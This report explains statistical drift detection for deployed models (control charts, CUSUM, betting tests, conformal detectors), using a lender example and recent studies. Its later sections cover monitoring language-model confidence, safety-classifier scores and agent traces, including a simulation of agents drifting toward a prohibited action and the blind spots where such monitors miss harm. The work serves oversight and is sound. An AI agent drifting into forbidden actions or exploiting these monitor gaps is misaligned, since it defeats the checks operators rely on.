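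The textbook standard error for a share, √(p(1 − p)/n), is correct only if the true approval rate is the same every day. In practice the rate might vary harmlessly by half a percentage point. With 1,000 decisions a day, this raises the false-alarm rate only from 0.27% to about 0.5%. With 100,000 decisions a day, chance variation is much smaller, so the limits are only 0.43 points either side of the average and about 40% of normal days fall outside them. Laney's correction, set out in *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan*, uses moving ranges to measure how much the daily shares actually vary, then widens the limits by the ratio of that variation to the textbook value, which is about 3.6 with 100,000 decisions.

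Quantiles of past data can set the limits without a formula. For example, the lender could use the lowest and highest daily counts in its sixty-day baseline. If days are interchangeable, a new normal day falls outside that range with probability 2/61, or about one false alarm a month. Making false alarms very rare requires a very long record. The lender would typically need more than five years of data to observe even one 1-in-2,000 day.

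Simulation can fill that gap. The procedure that du Pisanie and colleagues describe works for almost any statistic:

1. Draw a window of decisions at random, using the baseline shares.
2. Calculate the statistic for that window.
3. Repeat this many times, perhaps a million.
4. Sort the results and choose the threshold that the desired fraction of them exceeds.

For the lender, a million simulated days would give a good estimate of the 1-in-2,000 threshold. Simulation also works where the standard-error formula for entropy fails, such as when decisions are evenly split. But the simulated decisions are independent, and real decisions may depend on one another.

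### When decisions are not independent

Suppose the lender's applicants arrive in groups of five similar people, and everyone in a group always gets the same decision. A day's 1,000 decisions then carry only as much information as 200 independent ones, and the standard deviation of the approval count rises from about 15 to 32. The limits of 650 and 750 now give a false alarm on about one day in eight, instead of the expected one day in 2,000.

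*A Temporal Algebraic Framework* measured this effect for a classifier's running error rate, with the 0.98 fading described above. On an electricity dataset, the variance of the error rate was 9 times what it would have been with independent errors. Limits set at three standard errors, calculated as if errors were independent, would then be only one true standard error from the mean, and about 32% of checks would fall outside them. On an airline dataset, the estimated factor was 1.04. The electricity figure may include some real drift, which the paper did not separate out.

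Each day's value can also depend on the previous day's. If 60% of each day's deviation from the average carries over to the next, neighbouring values are similar and the moving range understates the real spread. A chart based on it would give a false alarm about one day in 17 instead of one in 370. Wieringa found that limits based on the full spread of such data avoid the extra false alarms but take longer to detect a real shift.

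*A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (2023) warns more generally that drift-detection methods designed for independent data do not work when the data depend on one another over time. When thresholds are set by simulation, resampling whole blocks of consecutive past decisions, such as complete days, partly addresses this problem because it preserves most of the dependence.

### Many signals at once

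The lender might monitor 20 signals, including the mix of decisions for several groups of applicants and the average of each main input. If each signal has a 5% chance of a false alarm at every check, and the signals are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With a permitted rate of 5% and 20 signals, each signal is tested at 0.25%, and the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the signals are related. The correction also makes each signal less sensitive, because the limits move from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors. A shift of three standard errors then raises an alarm about 49% of the time instead of 85%.

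The correction is stricter than necessary when signals move together, as approvals and declines do. The lender could instead calculate all 20 signals for each simulated or resampled day, record the most extreme value, and set a common threshold that this value exceeds on 5% of days. If a model has many inputs, Microsoft suggests monitoring only some of them, which reduces both noise and computation.

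The chance of a false alarm grows in the same way when a test is repeated. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) notes that a daily test at the 5% level will almost certainly give a false alarm within a year.

### A test of five detectors

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms in simulated monitoring, using a public dataset of about 30,000 people's incomes and personal details, with 14 features. Each simulated day's batch was a random sample from the same data as the baseline, so every alarm was false. Singh simulated 30 days for each batch size and repeated this with five random seeds.

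The study compared the PSI, with a cut-off of 0.2, with four other detectors. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of one feature. MMD and LSDD compare all the features together. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to distinguish new records from old ones, and raises an alarm if it succeeds too well. The table shows the average number of days with a false alarm, out of 30:

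| Batch size | PSI | KS | MMD | LSDD | Adversarial validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Singh concludes that PSI is suitable only for batches above about 200. That minimum depends on the cut-off of 0.2, and halving the cut-off would roughly double the batch size needed. It also depends on the data. By the chi-square approximation, the PSI of a ten-category feature should exceed 0.2 in about 1.8% of batches of 100. If any of the 14 features could raise the alarm, there would be alarms on about 7 days in 30, but they occurred on 29. Rare categories that are often missing from small batches may explain the additional alarms.

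A detector could raise few false alarms and still miss drift. When Singh gradually shifted people's ages by up to 20 years, using batches of 200, MMD never detected the change, while KS raised an alarm on 90% of the days with the largest shift.

The study's results for the Bonferroni correction are unreliable. According to the text, the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the tables show identical figures with and without it for KS, MMD and LSDD at every batch size. Singh also gives the corrected significance level for 14 features as 0.007, but 0.05/14 is about 0.0036. MMD and LSDD compare all the features in a single test, so they needed no correction for the number of features.

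The uncorrected figures are also puzzling, because a single daily test at the 5% level should average 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but MMD averaged about 0.2 and LSDD about 0.3 over all ten batch sizes. A level of 0.007 would give 0.21, so the "standard" and "corrected" rows may both come from the stricter setting. If so, the low false-alarm counts for these detectors don't show how they behave at the usual 5% level. The PSI results don't have this problem, because they used a fixed cut-off. But the daily samples were independent and had no weekly or seasonal patterns, so the PSI results are closer to a best case than to what a live system would produce.

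## What changes when the check is repeated without end?

The lender's limits of 650 and 750 approvals give a false alarm on about one normal day in 2,000, but the lender checks every day for as long as the system runs. If the checks are independent, each one multiplies the chance of having had no false alarm by 1,999/2,000. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore 17% after one year and 84% after ten. With any fixed false alarm rate above zero, this chance approaches 100% as the checks continue.

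### Three ways to limit false alarms

A designer can instead limit false alarms over a monitor's whole run. Let T be the number of the check at which the first alarm comes if nothing ever changes. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, sets out three common guarantees:

- **A minimum average run length:** the average of T is at least a chosen number, such as 370 checks.
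- **A fixed horizon:** the chance of a false alarm within the first H checks is at most α, such as 5% over a year.
- **All time:** the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, however long the monitor runs.

A long average run length does not rule out frequent early false alarms, as Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) warn in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*. If every check has a 1-in-370 chance of a false alarm, the average run length is 370 checks, but 63% of such monitors will have raised a false alarm by check 370, and 10% within the first 39 checks. A monitor that raised a false alarm at its first check half the time, and at check 739 otherwise, would also average 370 checks.

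A fixed horizon suits a lender that replaces its model every year. Keeping the chance of a false alarm below 5% over 365 daily checks requires a false-alarm rate of at most about 1 in 7,100 per check, which widens the limits from 3 standard errors to 3.8. With ten checks a day, the rate falls to 1 in 71,000 and the limits widen to 4.3.

No fixed false-alarm rate per check can meet the all-time guarantee, so the monitor has to become stricter over time. A monitor that meets this guarantee also meets the other two, because it has a positive chance of never raising a false alarm, which makes its average run length infinite. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recommend the all-time guarantee where false alarms are unacceptable, and the average run length where an occasional one is tolerable. The lender's analyst can investigate an alarm and restart the monitor, so a long average run length is probably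 enough. If an alarm automatically shut down all lending, the all-time guarantee would be more appropriate.

### CUSUM keeps a running total

A chart with fixed limits judges each window separately, so ten slightly low windows in a row don't trigger it. CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the deviations. To watch for a fall in approvals, the lender expresses each window's shortfall in standard errors, y, and updates a total C that starts at zero:

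new C = max(0, old C + y − k)

The alarm sounds when C exceeds a threshold h. A second total, with the sign of y reversed, detects a rise. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* sets k to half the shift the user wants to detect quickly. The total then tends to fall back to zero normally and to climb after a shift of that size. According to the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a chart with this k detects the target shift faster than any other chart with the same average run length.

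Suppose the lender uses windows of 100 decisions, ten a day. A normal window has 70 approvals, with a standard error of 4.6. The lender wants to detect a shift of one standard error, so k is 0.5, and it sets h to 5. Then the true approval rate falls by one standard error, to about 65.4%. The next ten windows might look like this:

| Window | Approvals | Shortfall y | Running total C |
|---|---|---|---|
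| 1 | 71 | −0.22 | 0 |
| 2 | 66 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 63 | 1.53 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 68 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 62 | 1.75 | 2.58 |
| 6 | 69 | 0.22 | 2.30 |
| 7 | 61 | 1.96 | 3.76 |
| 8 | 66 | 0.87 | 4.14 |
| 9 | 67 | 0.65 | 4.29 |
| 10 | 60 | 2.18 | 5.97 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at the end of the first day. A chart with limits at three standard errors would not have raised one, because no window had 56 approvals or fewer. The total was last at zero in window 1, so the fall probably began around then. Over the nine windows since, the average shortfall is k + C/9 = 0.5 + 5.97/9 ≈ 1.16 standard errors, or about five approvals per window.

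The textbook chapter compares the average number of observations before an alarm for the two methods. At ten windows a day, its figures convert to days as follows:

| True shift (standard errors) | Fixed limits: windows | CUSUM: windows | Fixed limits: days | CUSUM: days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370.4 | 465.4 | 37 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 155.2 | 38.0 | 15.5 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
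| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard error in about a quarter of the time that fixed limits need, and still gives fewer false alarms. Fixed limits are slightly faster for a very large shift, so many users run both charts. These figures assume independent windows and an exactly known baseline, and the run lengths will usually be shorter if either assumption fails.

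The chapter also describes a "headstart" for the period just after a repair, when the lender can't be sure the repair worked. Both totals restart at h/2 instead of zero. This cuts the average delay for a shift of one standard error from 10.4 windows to 6.35, while the average run length falls only from 465 to 430.

One false alarm every 47 days may still be too many for the lender. By a standard approximation, raising h from 5 to about 7 would reduce false alarms to one a year. CUSUM would then take about 14 windows instead of 10 to detect a shift of one standard error.

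### The shortest possible delay

In that example, making false alarms eight times rarer cost only four extra windows. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay in the limit of long run lengths, if the detector knows the old and new distributions. That delay is approximately

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new behaviour from the old, per decision, computed with natural logarithms. Making false alarms rarer adds little delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between them, but halving D doubles the delay.

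The payroll fault had a divergence of 0.07 bits per decision, or about 0.05 in natural logarithms. For an average run length of one year, or 365,000 decisions, the shortest delay is about 250 decisions, or six hours; for ten years, it is about 300 decisions. When approvals and declines were swapped, the divergence was 12 times as large, so 20 decisions would be enough.

If approvals fall from 70% to 67% and declines rise to match, the lender's original chart, with limits of 650 and 750, takes about twelve days on average to detect the change, with a false alarm every 2,000 days. The formula gives a shortest possible delay of about five days for the same false alarm rate. CUSUM can come close to that only if the lender correctly guesses the size of the drop when it sets k.

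The all-time guarantee costs more. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, show that it makes the delay grow with the time already elapsed. After a long run of t normal decisions, the expected delay is at least of the order of

ln(t/α) / D

for some change between decision t and decision 2t. This holds even for a detector that knows exactly what the old and new behaviour look like.

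The delay grows because the permitted 5% false-alarm chance has to cover every future moment when a change might begin. If the monitor allowed 0.005% for each possible starting point, it would use up the 5% within 1,000 decisions. The allowances must shrink, so a later change has to produce stronger evidence. The formula gives a delay of about 195 decisions if the payroll fault comes after one day, 311 after one year, and 357 after ten years. With a limit on the average run length instead, the worst-case delay is the same whenever the change comes.

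### Betting that something has changed

CUSUM needs a target shift, and its run length depends on how the statistic varies. A betting test can provide a guarantee that holds however long monitoring continues, without requiring a target shift or knowledge of how the statistic varies. It treats monitoring as a game in which a gambler bets imaginary money that behaviour has changed. If nothing has changed, every bet is fair and the gambler is unlikely ever to become rich.

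*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* builds such a test from a classifier's predictive entropy. For the lender, it would work as follows:

1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. Before the next application arrives, choose a bet ε between −2 and 2. A positive ε is a bet that entropy has risen, and a negative one that it has fallen.
3. Compute the model's predictive entropy for that application and find its rank u, the share of baseline entropies that are no higher.
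4. Multiply the stake by 1 + ε(u − 0.5).
5. Raise an alarm if the stake has reached 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. Otherwise, return to step 2.

If the entropies still follow the baseline distribution, the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average one half. The multiplier then averages exactly 1, whatever ε is. Suppose the gambler keeps ε at 1 for five applicants:

| Applicant | Entropy (bits) | Rank u | Multiplier | Stake |
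|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.45 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 2.19 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.35 | 2.96 |

Four of the five applicants had unusually high entropy, so the stake nearly tripled. If it kept growing at this average rate, it would pass 20 at the 14th applicant.

Mathematicians call the stake in such a game a test martingale. It never becomes negative, and if nothing has changed, its expected next value equals its current value. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a test martingale starting at 1 has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. If a gambler who stops on reaching 20 got there more than one time in 20, the gambler would finish with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The limit covers the whole run, so the lender can check the stake after every decision without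 adding to the risk of a false alarm.

The method learns ε from past ranks, and the false-alarm limit still holds as long as the method fixes each bet before the next rank arrives. In tests on image classifiers, ε stayed near zero on normal images and rose when the images became corrupted.

The bet is only on the average rank. If half of the applicants moved to rank 0.1 and half to 0.9, the average would still be one half and the gambler could not expect to profit. Like any monitor of predictive entropy, the test would also miss payroll errors that moved an estimate from 95% to 5%. It can also be triggered by a harmless shift in class priors, which changes the mix of cases and therefore the mix of entropies.

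The all-time limit also assumes that the lender knows the baseline distribution exactly. With a baseline of 1,000 decisions, the average rank of normal new cases is typically off by about 0.01. A gambler who learned to bet on that error would reach a stake of 20 after roughly 5,000 decisions, which would cause a false alarm within a week.

Liu and colleagues use a correction by Shaer and colleagues (2026) that deducts a small amount from every bet, based on how wrong the baseline could be. With 1,000 baseline decisions, a common version of the correction makes the gambler lose money unless the average rank moves by more than 0.043. With the lender's 60,000 decisions, that threshold falls to 0.006. There is still a small chance that the baseline is more wrong than the deduction allows for. If that chance is 5% and α is 5%, the overall limit on the chance of a false alarm is just under 10%.

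### Why a gambler should start again

A fixed bet is slow to detect a change that comes late. With ε at 1 and nothing changed, the stake shrinks by about 4.4% per decision in a typical run, because a percentage loss outweighs an equal percentage gain. After one normal day of 1,000 decisions, it has usually fallen to around 10^−20. At the five-applicant growth rate, the stake would then need about 220 decisions to reach 20, instead of 14.

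Learning the bets reduces this loss but doesn't remove it. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, an earlier method with learned bets took a median of 24 observations to detect a change at the start, but 216 when the same change came after 4,000 normal observations.

Their remedy is to divide the initial stake among many gamblers. One gambler starts betting at each decision and holds its share in cash until then. The shares add up to 1, so the total is still a fair game with the same false-alarm limit. The gambler that starts just after the change has lost nothing in the normal period, although its share is small. The first gambler gets 37% of the stake, the one starting at decision 1,000 gets about 0.0015%, and the one starting a year in gets about one part in 86 million.

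At the five-applicant growth rate, a gambler who started after one day would need about 65 decisions to bring the total to 20 single-handedly, and one who started after a year about 98. The actual delay would be somewhat longer, because each gambler also has to learn the right bet and pay the tax.

The gain also appeared with real entropies. After 8,000 normal images, with a baseline of 1,000, the method took a median of 51 corrupted images to detect the change, compared with 245 for the earlier method. But the published algorithm's memory use grows with the square of the number of observations, and the largest timing test covered 12,000. At 1,000 decisions a day, the lender would soon have to give the algorithm one figure per window instead of one per decision.

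### E-detectors and methods without a baseline

A lender that can accept an occasional false alarm can give every new gambler a full stake of 1 instead of a shrinking share. The gamblers' total money is then one kind of e-detector, which Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, describe as the change-detection counterpart of a betting test. If nothing has changed, the expected total after m decisions is at most m, the amount the gamblers were given to start with.

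Raising an alarm when the total reaches A guarantees an average run length of at least A decisions. The chance of a false alarm within the first m decisions is at most m/A. If the lender sets A to 3.65 million, which is ten years of decisions, the chance of a false alarm in the first year is at most 10%. A gambler who starts at the change and wins at the five-applicant rate needs about 70 decisions to reach A, no matter when the change happens.

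Saha and Ramdas also remove the need to describe normal behaviour in advance. Their detector adds up the gamblers' evidence against each distribution that the data might have followed throughout, and raises an alarm only when there is enough evidence against every one. This is useful for a new system with no trusted baseline, but the detector cannot distinguish a fault present from the first decision from normal behaviour.

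Conformal methods avoid a fixed baseline differently, by ranking each new case among all the cases so far. If the cases are independent and nothing has changed, these ranks spread evenly whatever the underlying distribution, so there is no baseline error to account for. Until recently, research on these methods mostly concerned false alarms and studied detection speed through simulations. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the standard versions can be very slow to detect a change. Under an all-time guarantee, their delay can grow in proportion to the length of the normal period. Under a limit on the average run length, it can grow with the square root of that length instead of its logarithm.

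Their own version restarts the bets and learns which feature of the data to rank. In the limit, it detects changes that come after a long normal period with the shortest possible delay. In a simulation that tested the restarts alone, the typical delay for the latest change was about 350 times shorter than with the standard method. The simulated change was a simple shift in the average of normally distributed numbers, so the ratio could be very different for the lender's data.

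### Ignoring shifts that do no harm

The tests so far raise an alarm at any change they can detect, including an improvement. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a betting test that tries to adapt to mild shifts in the inputs and to raise an alarm only when adaptation fails. In one example, a hospital model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The test should raise an alarm if the patients are much older than those in the training data or if a new microbe is especially severe in children, but not if there is an influx of young adults, who are well represented in that data.

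WATCH ranks the model's error on each new case among its errors on earlier cases and bets on those ranks. A second betting test monitors only the inputs. When the second test detects a shift, WATCH gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new population. If the model's errors are still normal for such cases, the stake in the first test doesn't grow.

Together, the two tests also suggest a cause. If both raise an alarm, the inputs are probably too unfamiliar for the adaptation to handle. If only the main test does, the cause is probably concept drift, but this is less certain because the input test may have missed a shift in the inputs.

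In a test on medical spending, Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless shift after which the model's predicted ranges contained the true value more often than before. A standard conformal test raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. In a separate test with concept drift in the same data, with a 1% limit on false alarms over all time, WATCH needed 116 cases on average to raise an alarm, while the risk-tracking test by Podkopaev and Ramdas needed 537. WATCH was faster partly because it can react to any unexplained change in the errors, whereas the risk test raises an alarm only once performance is shown to be worse. Replacing the all-time limit with a looser guarantee, an average run length of 20,000, reduced WATCH's delay by 14 cases, to 102.

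Each of those cases needs a label, so WATCH would be slow to help a lender that waits a year for repayment records. Its guarantee also requires that the order of past cases not help predict the next one, a condition the first four versions of the paper left out. Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with three cases and corrected the theorem. They state that the correction doesn't affect the experiments.

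### How a baseline can absorb a change

A rolling baseline limits the time available to detect even a sudden change. Suppose approvals drop overnight from 700 a day to 670 and stay there, and the lender sets its alarm limits 50 above and below the average of the previous 30 days. On the first day, the count is 30 below the baseline and the chance of an alarm is about 8%. Each day after that, the baseline moves one approval closer to the new level. By day 31, it contains only new behaviour and the gap is zero. The chance of at least one alarm in those 30 days is a little under one half. With a frozen baseline, an alarm would almost certainly come within two months.

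Song describes a general problem with detectors that keep no earlier evidence. Once the reference data and the current window both come from after a change, they no longer differ, and the detector may miss the change permanently.

Conformal methods that compare each new case with a growing record have the same weakness, but it develops more slowly. Suppose a fault begins after 1,000 normal decisions and pushes every new entropy above all the old ones. The first faulty cases rank near 1. After 1,000 faulty cases, new ones rank at 0.75 on average, because half of the record is now faulty. After 9,000, they rank at 0.55, close to the 0.5 average expected without a fault, so further cases add little evidence to a test that hasn't yet raised an alarm.

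CUSUM gives some protection because it accumulates evidence over several days. With h at 5, it detects a fall of 30 in daily approvals, about two standard errors of the daily count, in about four days. By then, the 30-day baseline has dropped by only about a tenth of that amount. A slow decline could still go undetected if the daily shortfall from the rolling baseline never exceeded k, so the lender also needs a CUSUM against a frozen baseline.

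## How well do these signals detect drift in tests?

CUSUM can only detect a change that moves the statistic it sums. In an experiment from October 2026, Saeed and colleagues ran the same CUSUM on several signals from the same language model. For one kind of drift, it raised an alarm in 98% of tests with one signal and in 6% with another.

### One alarm rule, several signals

Saeed and colleagues tested two Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, that choose from a numbered list of options and give a probability for each. A company might use such a model to sort customers' messages by topic. Each test stream had 200 normal items followed by 200 from a shifted source, with 50 streams per source. They set each alarm threshold by simulation so that at most 5% of streams without a shift would raise an alarm.

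The researchers tested four kinds of shift. In domain shift, the later items came from unfamiliar tasks: bank customers' requests with 77 possible categories, financial tweets with 20, or exam questions with four answers. In the new-class test, half of the requests fitted none of the named categories. In class-prior shift, some news topics became 10 or 100 times as common as others. For the last kind, they altered the options, for example by reordering them or adding a near-copy of one.

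The table shows the percentage of fully shifted streams that each monitor detected, with the smaller model first. The last column shows the percentage of unshifted streams in which the monitor raised a false alarm. "Distance" is how far the model's internal representation of an item lies from those of normal items. "Error risk" comes from a small second model that combines several signs of uncertainty.

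| Signal and alarm rule | Domain shift | New classes | Class-prior shift | Altered options | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, CUSUM | 98 / 97 | 98 / 94 | 0 / 0 | 34 / 8 | 2 / 5 |
| Entropy, CUSUM | 33 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 5 | 4 / 4 |
| Distance, CUSUM | 97 / 98 | 98 / 98 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 6 / 5 |
| Error risk, CUSUM | 99 / 97 | 100 / 98 | 0 / 0 | 36 / 20 | 7 / 3 |
| Error risk, KS test | 97 / 99 | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 31 / 33 | 3 / 7 |
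| Mix of predicted labels, chi-square test | 97 / 94 | 94 / 98 | 95 / 99 | 70 / 64 | 6 / 10 |

No signal based on confidence or distance detected class-prior shift, because each item still looked normal and the model's confidence did not change. The label test, which compares how often each label was predicted in the latest 50 decisions with its usual share, detected the shift after about 36 items on average. For small changes, the test's chi-square statistic is proportional to the divergence from the baseline, so the lender's divergence monitor would behave similarly.

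However, the shift that only the label test could detect did little harm. The smaller model answered about 90% of the shifted news items correctly, compared with 78.5% of normal items, because news items were easier than average. The larger model's accuracy stayed at 91% with the milder imbalance and fell to 87% with the severe one. The confidence monitors caught the most damaging shift, in which the smaller model got only 19% of bank requests right. The top-probability monitor detected domain shifts within about six items on average.

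Weaker shifts were harder to detect. When only half of the later items came from the shifted source, the label test caught 80% of class-prior shifts with the smaller model and 86% with the larger one. For the larger model, the top-probability monitor's detection rate for new classes dropped from 94% to 34%.

The label test's false-alarm rate reached 10% with the larger model, twice the 5% target. The average rate across all 12 results in the table is 5.2%, so some of the excess may be chance. Saeed and colleagues recommend running the distance and label monitors together, which covers all four kinds of shift. But at the rates in the table, the pair could raise false alarms on up to 12% of normal streams with the smaller model and 15% with the larger.

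Even the 5% target is loose for continuous use. If the streams without a shift were also 400 items long, the target allows one false alarm in about 8,000 decisions, or one every eight days at the lender. A stricter threshold would delay detection further. The results also come from one trained version of each model, and the 50 streams from each source probably reused the same few hundred items, so they are weaker evidence than 50 independent streams.

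### Why entropy did so badly

Entropy and top probability both measure the model's confidence, so the gap between 33% and 98% is surprising. Saeed and colleagues describe the entropy only as "normalized", without giving a formula, and they don't say whether they used CUSUM to detect rises, falls or both.

Normalising usually means dividing the entropy by log2 K, its maximum for K options, so the result depends heavily on the number of options. Suppose the model gives one answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 90%. The entropy is 0.47 bits and the maximum is 1 bit, so the normalised value is 0.47. For a bank request with 77 categories, suppose the model gives its first choice 50% and five others 10% each. The entropy is 2.16 bits, but the maximum is 6.27 bits, so the normalised value is only 0.34. The model is much less sure of its answer to the bank request, yet a CUSUM looking for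 a rise in normalised entropy would register a fall from the first decision to the second.

The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. The normal items included yes-or-no questions, and the new-class test, where entropy detected nothing, had 16 options. The 33% detection rate for domain shift is what the monitor would get if it caught every stream of four-option exam questions and none from the two tasks with longer lists, but the published results don't separate the three tasks.

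The lender's model always has two outcomes, so the top probability determines the entropy exactly. This experiment therefore gives the lender little reason to drop predictive entropy. If the number of options varies between cases, a company should compare entropy only between cases with the same number, or monitor the top probability as well.

### Scores from safety classifiers

A safety classifier scores how harmful each prompt sent to a language model appears. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests whether a monitor can detect changes in these scores. Its 800 test cells cover every combination of four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window lengths and 20 random seeds.

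The monitor used the KS statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with an equal number from the start of the stream. To set the threshold, Leong ran 50 streams without a shift, recorded the highest value in each, and took the 97th percentile.

The monitor raised an alarm after the shift in 91.5% of cells. In some of those cells, it also raised one on a matching stream without the shift, so the alarm might have occurred anyway. The detection rate was 86.8% when counting only cells where the matching stream triggered no alarm. With a window of 100 prompts, the average delay was 39.7 prompts, so new prompts typically made up about 40% of the window when the monitor raised the alarm.

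Leong states that the benchmark measures a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy, so these figures do not show how well the monitor detects a classifier that has got worse. The reference prompts were harmless and most of the shifted ones were harmful, so a classifier that worked perfectly would give the shifted prompts much higher scores, and the monitor would raise an alarm. If the classifier mistook harmful prompts for harmless ones, their scores would look normal and the alarm might never come.

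False alarms depended strongly on the traffic used to set the threshold. On streams like those used for calibration, the rate ranged from 2% to 9.5% depending on the classifier, whereas a threshold at the 97th percentile should give 3%. With only 50 calibration streams, the two or three most extreme ones determine that percentile. On a more varied mix of prompts, like that of a real service, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent, which would raise a 3% rate to about 16%. Leong found that the monitor needed recalibration on representative traffic, much as the lender's baseline needs both weekdays and weekends.

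A betting-style detector did better, with false alarms on at most 1% of streams, but it had 500 reference scores, while the KS monitor had 100 or 200. In a related comparison, Leong found that this difference in reference data explained another betting test's apparent advantage in detecting weak shifts.

Leong also recommends tuning the monitor separately for each classifier, because the classifier that raises alarms fastest for one kind of shift could be slower for another. The evidence for this is less secure, since the combination of classifier and shift explained 19% of the variation in delay among cells with a recorded delay, but only 2% to 3% in an analysis that allowed for the missing cells.

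### Warning from an agent's mix of actions

An agent's behaviour may change before it does anything forbidden. To illustrate how much warning that could give, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, ran a simulation at the bank Santander's AI lab. Their indicator compares the observed mix of actions P with the expected mix Q:

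indicator = 1 − ½ [D(P‖M) + D(Q‖M)]

Here M is the average of the two mixes and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in bits. The indicator is 1 when the mixes are identical and 0 when they have no action in common. Unlike D(P‖Q), it stays finite when an action appears that never occurred in the baseline. For the lender, it would be 0.79 on the day approvals and declines were swapped, but 0.98 on the payroll Tuesday, so its alarm threshold would have to be very close to 1.

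The simulated agents chose among eight types of action, one of them prohibited. Each simulation lasted 300 steps, with 400 decisions per step. In the drifting runs, the permitted actions changed in frequency for 70 steps before the prohibited action became more common. A violation began when the prohibited action exceeded 10% of decisions. The researchers compared their indicator with a monitor that counted only prohibited actions, and allowed each a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

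The indicator gave a median of 65 steps of warning before the violation, compared with 12 for the count of prohibited actions. Most of that lead came from the test's design. The researchers set the drift to run for 70 steps before the prohibited action became more frequent, so the count had nothing to detect until then.

In the simulation, every change in the mix of permitted actions also led to a violation. In a real bank, an agent's mix of actions might change because customers ask for different things, and the simulation doesn't measure how many alarms such harmless changes would cause. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues accept that the result does not show that the indicator is better in general, and that it can miss harms that don't change the mix of actions it monitors.

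In their second simulation, a consistency check missed a gradual drift. 200 credit-scoring components assessed two groups of equally creditworthy applicants, one of which had sparse credit records. Each component treated applicants with the same estimated risk alike, so the check on that rule never found a violation. But the simulation made the components treat uncertain estimates slightly more cautiously at each step, and the gap in approval rates between the groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points. Monitoring approval rates by group would detect this if the bank knows each applicant's group.

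### Which behaviour predicts failure?

An agent's trace contains more information than its mix of actions. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether traces can be used to predict that a task will fail. The researchers used recorded runs to map which actions follow which, and how often. A step that rarely follows the preceding one has high surprise. They then trained a classifier on surprise and other features, such as the error rate after each type of action, using runs with known outcomes.

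AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On nine datasets, the trained classifier had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.94. A simpler classifier that used only the length of a run and the entropy of its actions scored between 0.56 and 0.77, so on some tasks these two features were barely better than guessing.

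Single signals were less reliable still, because their meaning changed with the task. Cho and colleagues counted loops, in which an agent returns to an earlier type of action, and scored each run on the assumption that more loops mean failure:

| Dataset | Task | Average loops, successful runs | Average loops, failed runs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Fixing software | 25.3 | 54.8 | 0.67 |
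| tau2-bench airline | Customer service | 17.1 | 21.5 | 0.66 |
| tau2-bench telecom | Customer service | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.56 |
| AgentNet | Using a desktop computer | 28.1 | 21.0 | 0.31 |
| WebArena | Using websites | 9.9 | 6.4 | 0.29 |

Coding agents often looped when they failed, whereas web agents looped more when they succeeded because they explored more pages. An AUROC of 0.29 is worse than guessing, but it would become 0.71 if the monitor treated few loops as the danger sign. The operator needs some runs with known outcomes to learn whether many loops or few indicate failure.

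An entropy measure, which describes how varied the lengths of repeated action sequences are, reversed in the same way. It scored 0.70 on SWE-agent but 0.31 on GUI-Odyssey, a set of phone-app tasks. Cho and colleagues measured another form of entropy, the uncertainty about an agent's next action given its previous three. It barely distinguished success from failure, differing by at most 0.07 bits between successful and failed runs.

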